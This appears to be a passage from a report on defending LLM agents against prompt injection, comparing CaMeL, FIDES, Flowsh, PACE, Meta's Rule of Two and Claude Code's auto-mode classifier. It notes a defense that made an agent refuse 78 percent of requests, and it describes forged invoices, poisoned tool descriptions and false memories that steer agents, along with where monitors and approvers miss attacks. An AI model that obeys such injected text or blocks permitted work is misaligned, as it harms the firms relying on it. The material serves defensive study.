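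For the invoice, the program might fetch the invoice, extract the total and the order number, look up the order, compare the totals and create a draft using the account in the firm's records. The model writes the whole program before anyone opens the invoice. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the total and the order number. Simon Willison proposed this division of labor, called the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. Hostile text can make the second model return a false total, but it can't add a step that emails the ledger.

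A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the program can't add a step that turns out to be useful. If an invoice mentions a credit note, for example, the program has no instruction to fetch it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of calls depends on tool results. The sequence depends on them in 5 percent of the office tasks, 10 percent of the travel tasks and about 44 percent of the banking tasks. Many of those banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

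*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the same idea as a general principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful security guarantees with current language models, so its patterns restrict what each agent can do. These restrictions suit an invoice assistant, whose work follows much the same steps every time, but are a poor fit for an assistant that employees use for all kinds of tasks.

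### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a more flexible planner called FIDES around information-flow control. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label is $T$ for trusted or $U$ for untrusted. The secrecy label in this example is $L$ for data the supplier may see and $H$ for data that must stay inside the firm. When software combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and secret if any input was secret. The symbol for this combination is $\sqcup$, called a join:

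$$(T,H) \sqcup (U,L) = (U,H).$$

The employee's request is $(T,L)$. The invoice is $(U,L)$, because the supplier wrote it and already knows what it contains. The ledger and the firm's record of the supplier's bank account are $(T,H)$.

Two rules then determine what the assistant may do. An action with consequences, such as creating a payment draft, requires trusted inputs. Data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

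| Proposed call | Data behind it | Combined label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the comparison to the supplier | Request, invoice, ledger | $(U,H)$ | Blocked, because the supplier may not read $H$ |
| Create a draft with the amount and account from the firm's records | Request, ledger, supplier record | $(T,H)$ | Allowed, because every input is trusted and the draft stays inside the firm |
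| Create a draft with the account number on the invoice | Request, invoice, ledger | $(U,H)$ | Needs a person, because an untrusted input would direct money |

FIDES refuses any call that breaks a rule. The firm can add an option to send the third call to a person, and could do the same for the first if it wanted employees to be able to release ledger data.

The second call is labeled trusted only if the planning model never read the invoice. Nobody can tell which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. If the planning model read the invoice, all its later calls would be untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted content in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its content. If the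 answer can only be yes or no, a policy may let the planning model read it, since a one-bit answer can't contain an instruction.

Even a one-bit answer from the quarantined model can mislead. If a forger knows what the firm ordered, they can make the invoice total match, and the model will correctly report that it does. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which leaves the plan intact but gives the user a useless result. A firm can require trusted arguments as well as a trusted plan, but then the assistant can't forward any summary of outside email on its own.

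FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't flow directly into places an outsider can see. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant emails suppliers only when the ledger shows a dispute, the arrival of an email reveals something about the ledger, even if its text is harmless. Costa and colleagues chose not to require a stronger property that would prevent this, because it would essentially forbid any outward call after the agent has read something secret. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. If somebody altered the supplier's bank account number in the firm's records last month, FIDES would still label the false number as trusted.

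With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. (The suite's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them.) But FIDES completed fewer tasks, averaging 50 percent across the four environments compared with 84 percent for the ordinary agent. Most of this loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables rather than from blocked calls, since FIDES completed only 61 percent even with its policies switched off. With the policies on, switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised completion in the travel environment from 41 to 68 percent.

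*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends these labels to the command line, where the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. It tracks which files and network addresses a command uses as it runs. It holds file changes in a separate layer until they pass a check, and it checks each network request before sending it, because a request can't be taken back once a server has received it. It also stores the labels with the files, so a note that an agent copied from a web page in one session is still labelled untrusted when another session opens it. This would help against the long-lived false memories described earlier.

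Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh in November on GPT-6.2 Sol, running 17 office-style tasks three times each. With nobody available to approve actions, Flowsh completed 30 of the 51 runs, while an unprotected agent completed 48. Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model, even though the test assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output from then on. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection.

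### Tying each argument to its source

A tool call can legitimately mix trusted and untrusted content. For example, a payment draft needs an account number that the firm trusts, but its comment field could quote the invoice verbatim. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a policy that classifies every field of every call. Text that an outsider could have written can fill a comment as inert data, but it can fill a protected field only after trusted code has checked it and released it for that field. An order number from the invoice could pass such a check if it matches an open order. That release would not permit setting the account number or marking the draft as approved.

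The system also requires a permission for each call. The permission is tied to a fingerprint of the exact action, and carrying out the action uses it up. In ten fault tests with 29 attempts to use a permission, no action happened twice. This would address the problem of MCP clients resending a request after losing a connection, provided that the finance system also recognizes repeats.

For program code, database commands and similar material, checking the text isn't enough, because the harm comes from what the text does when it runs. The system therefore ties its approval to the exact effect, such as which lines of which files will change. It relies on validators written for that effect to check whether it is desirable.

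In 400 software repair episodes, agents behind this check completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorized field, effect or call got through. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 produced output the system couldn't parse, 61 proposed changes it didn't authorize, and 35 were allowed to proceed but failed the task. Santos-Grueiro doesn't report how many of the 400 tasks an agent would have completed without the check, so we don't know how many completions the check prevented.

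*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks just before each call. One traces every argument back through earlier steps to find any path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect. The other compares the call's effects with permissions derived only from the user's request. Li and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the two checks together block every such path that the system has recorded. PACE misses secrets that have been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces, and it can't track what happens inside a tool.

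The proof applies to a strict version of PACE, but all the experiments use a looser one that can restore a call the path check blocked if the permission check approves it. When the parts were tested separately, the path check alone cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 76.8 to 13.6 percent, which explains the exception. With everything turned on, the share was 67.2 percent. The looser version keeps the permission guarantee for most restored calls but can lose the path guarantee.

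### Comparing the results

| Design and test | Tasks completed, without and with it | Successful attacks, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About the same | 39.9%, 1.0% |
| FIDES on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84%, 50% | 152, 0 |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8%, 57.0% | 100%, 36.1% |
| PACE on AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8%, 72.1% | 100%, 8.1% |
| Flowsh on office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approvals | 94.1%, 58.8% | 100%, 0% |
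| Context-to-Execution Integrity on software repair | Not compared, 57.8% | Not compared, none observed |

The rows are hard to rank. The CaMeL and PACE figures are for whichever type of attack worked best, while Progent's are overall rates. Li and colleagues also ran the CaMeL tests themselves, as a comparison for their own system, and the policies they used may differ from those CaMeL's designers would have written.

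Some of the reruns are odd enough to suggest a problem with configuration or scoring. On WASP, a suite of web tasks, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 4.8 percent of the time without a defense and 23.8 percent with FIDES. A planner that hides untrusted text should not make attacks five times as likely to succeed. The reruns of Progent are more plausible, though less favorable than its original results. When attackers poisoned tool descriptions, Progent reduced their success rate from 86.9 to 46.4 percent, but the agent refused 78 percent of requests, up from 28 percent. Rules that a model drafts from a request may be less effective when the tool descriptions are deceptive.

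Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an adaptive attacker on 30 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases without PACE and in none with it. With so few cases, the attacker's true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11 percent.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind also use more tokens than a filter or a trained model would. Delay depends on where the model runs. On local hardware, the field-by-field masking in Santos-Grueiro's system took a median of 0.16 milliseconds per case. With hosted models, the system needed separate requests for reading and for writing, and complete AgentDojo requests took 9 to 15 seconds.

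Kolluri and colleagues report that labels reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent, but they argue that the usual comparison with an agent that runs freely is unfair, because an unprotected agent in a real firm stops to ask a person before doing anything important. They propose counting how often an agent needs a person to finish its work. By that measure labels save effort, since the agent has to ask only about calls that the rules can't clear. Flowsh completed 45 of 51 office runs, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. An agent that asked about every action it couldn't show to be safe completed 49, with 6.7 requests per completed task.

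Prudentia further reduces requests for human approval by telling the model which rules apply, so that the model can take them into account when planning. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If a colleague's email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement makes the whole email trusted, so overlooking one hostile line removes the protection for everything that follows.

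### The Rule of Two

Many firms will never label their data, and for them there are simpler rules. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a warning against giving one agent private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for design. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

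- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule covers fraudulent payments as well as data theft.

The invoice assistant has all three properties. The firm could accept invoices only from verified senders, though an invoice sent from a hijacked mailbox would still pass. It could use a session without ledger access to read the invoice and fill in a short form. Or it could keep all three and have a manager check every draft, as it does now.

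Meta's rule is easy to apply because a developer can check it on a diagram without tracking any data. But without tracking data, the developer can miss a false memory that carries hostile text from one session into a later one with access to the ledger and email, since each session appears to have only two properties. Labels stored with the data would catch this. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a session, which is safe only if the change can't be reversed. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

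The rule aims to prevent the worst results of injection, and Meta lists problems the rule doesn't cover, including misinformation in an agent's answers, ordinary mistakes and excessive privileges. Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it, which is a serious problem because the rule falls back on human approval.

### How well people approve

Nearly every design above sends its hardest cases to a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

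Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

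The testers were working on somebody else's code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it was about to replace the prompts. But ordinary users' behavior supports the same conclusion. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

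This affects the approval figures for Flowsh, because its tests used an ideal approver who denied every call that the attack had influenced. If real people refuse 17 percent of dangerous requests at their most alert, about 83 percent of the attacks that reach them go through. Without an approval option, Flowsh would have blocked those attacks. Asking people less often helps, but the experiment suggests it doesn't help nearly enough.

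Users might review requests more carefully if they were asked better questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since a user may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted. Still, people evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. A prompt can also include more than the command. For example, Flowsh's prompt can warn that confidential data may leak or that a protected file will change.

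The manager who signs the payment draft has a similar problem. If the draft appears next to the forged invoice, the account numbers match and nothing looks wrong. Software that tracks where data came from could show that the number came from an email and differs from the one on file. The manager would then know to call the supplier, using a phone number from the firm's own records.

### Objections

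Writing the policies takes more work than it sounds. Santos-Grueiro's policies classified 149 fields for 24 kinds of action. A first review found 18 problems, half of them serious, such as approvals that the system would accept in ordinary prose. The system's designer wrote these policies, and most firms would do worse. Progent has a model write the policies, but this means trusting that model's first draft. Some labels take almost no work, since the sender and recipients of an email are a reasonable guess at who may read it. The effort is also most worthwhile when the same job recurs. A firm that processes 500 invoices a month can justify spending a week on the rules for one payment draft, but nobody will do that for a question an employee asks once.

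When an agent works through the screen, such policies have only its mouse clicks to check. For agents that use a web browser, Christodorescu and colleagues point to a sandbox called ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages the browser has to send to a website when the agent clicks. Unlike the clicks, these messages usually identify the operation. ceLLMate needs each website's developers to explain what their messages mean, and Christodorescu and colleagues list automatically writing such rules from a user's request as an open problem. Flowsh similarly checks the effects of shell commands on files and the network. Neither approach helps when a desktop program changes its own records without sending a message that anyone can interpret.

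The most damaging objection is that useful work often needs the combination that the rules forbid. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks that didn't need both untrusted and secret data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did, such as preparing a payment from an invoice. Those 27 runs were more than half of the test. With the ideal approver, Flowsh completed 21 of them and made about 2.5 approval requests per completed task.

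The assistant can reduce the problem by using the invoice only to identify the order and taking the amount and account number from trusted records, as in the second row of the label example. This works for most invoices. When a supplier has changed banks, though, the new account number has to come from outside those records, and no label can establish whether it is genuine. The firm has to check that some other way, as it did before it had an assistant.

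### What products use

Kim and colleagues write that coding agents today rely mainly on approval prompts and sandboxes. The fixed rules in products tend to be coarse. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools without asking and asks the user before running others. A Microsoft policy, still in preview, keeps outside email away from the company's office Copilot, which removes one of the three properties in Meta's rule. Code for FIDES and AgentGuard is public, and Flowsh is a prototype.

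In the largest recent change, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The user's own permission rules still run first, except for rules broad enough to allow any program. The classifier is separate from the model doing the work, but it is also a learned model, so it has a measured success rate but can't guarantee that it will block every such call.

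In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than humans did, and it did equally well late in a session. It missed 12 percent of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to find its weaknesses, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against these models, so the test shows little about what the classifier added.

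OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. In the same test, which Anthropic commissioned, it reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0 to 5.8 percent. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Auto mode has something closer to a firm limit. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination falls into a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, so a user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The limit still depends on a model recognizing that an action belongs to the category. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
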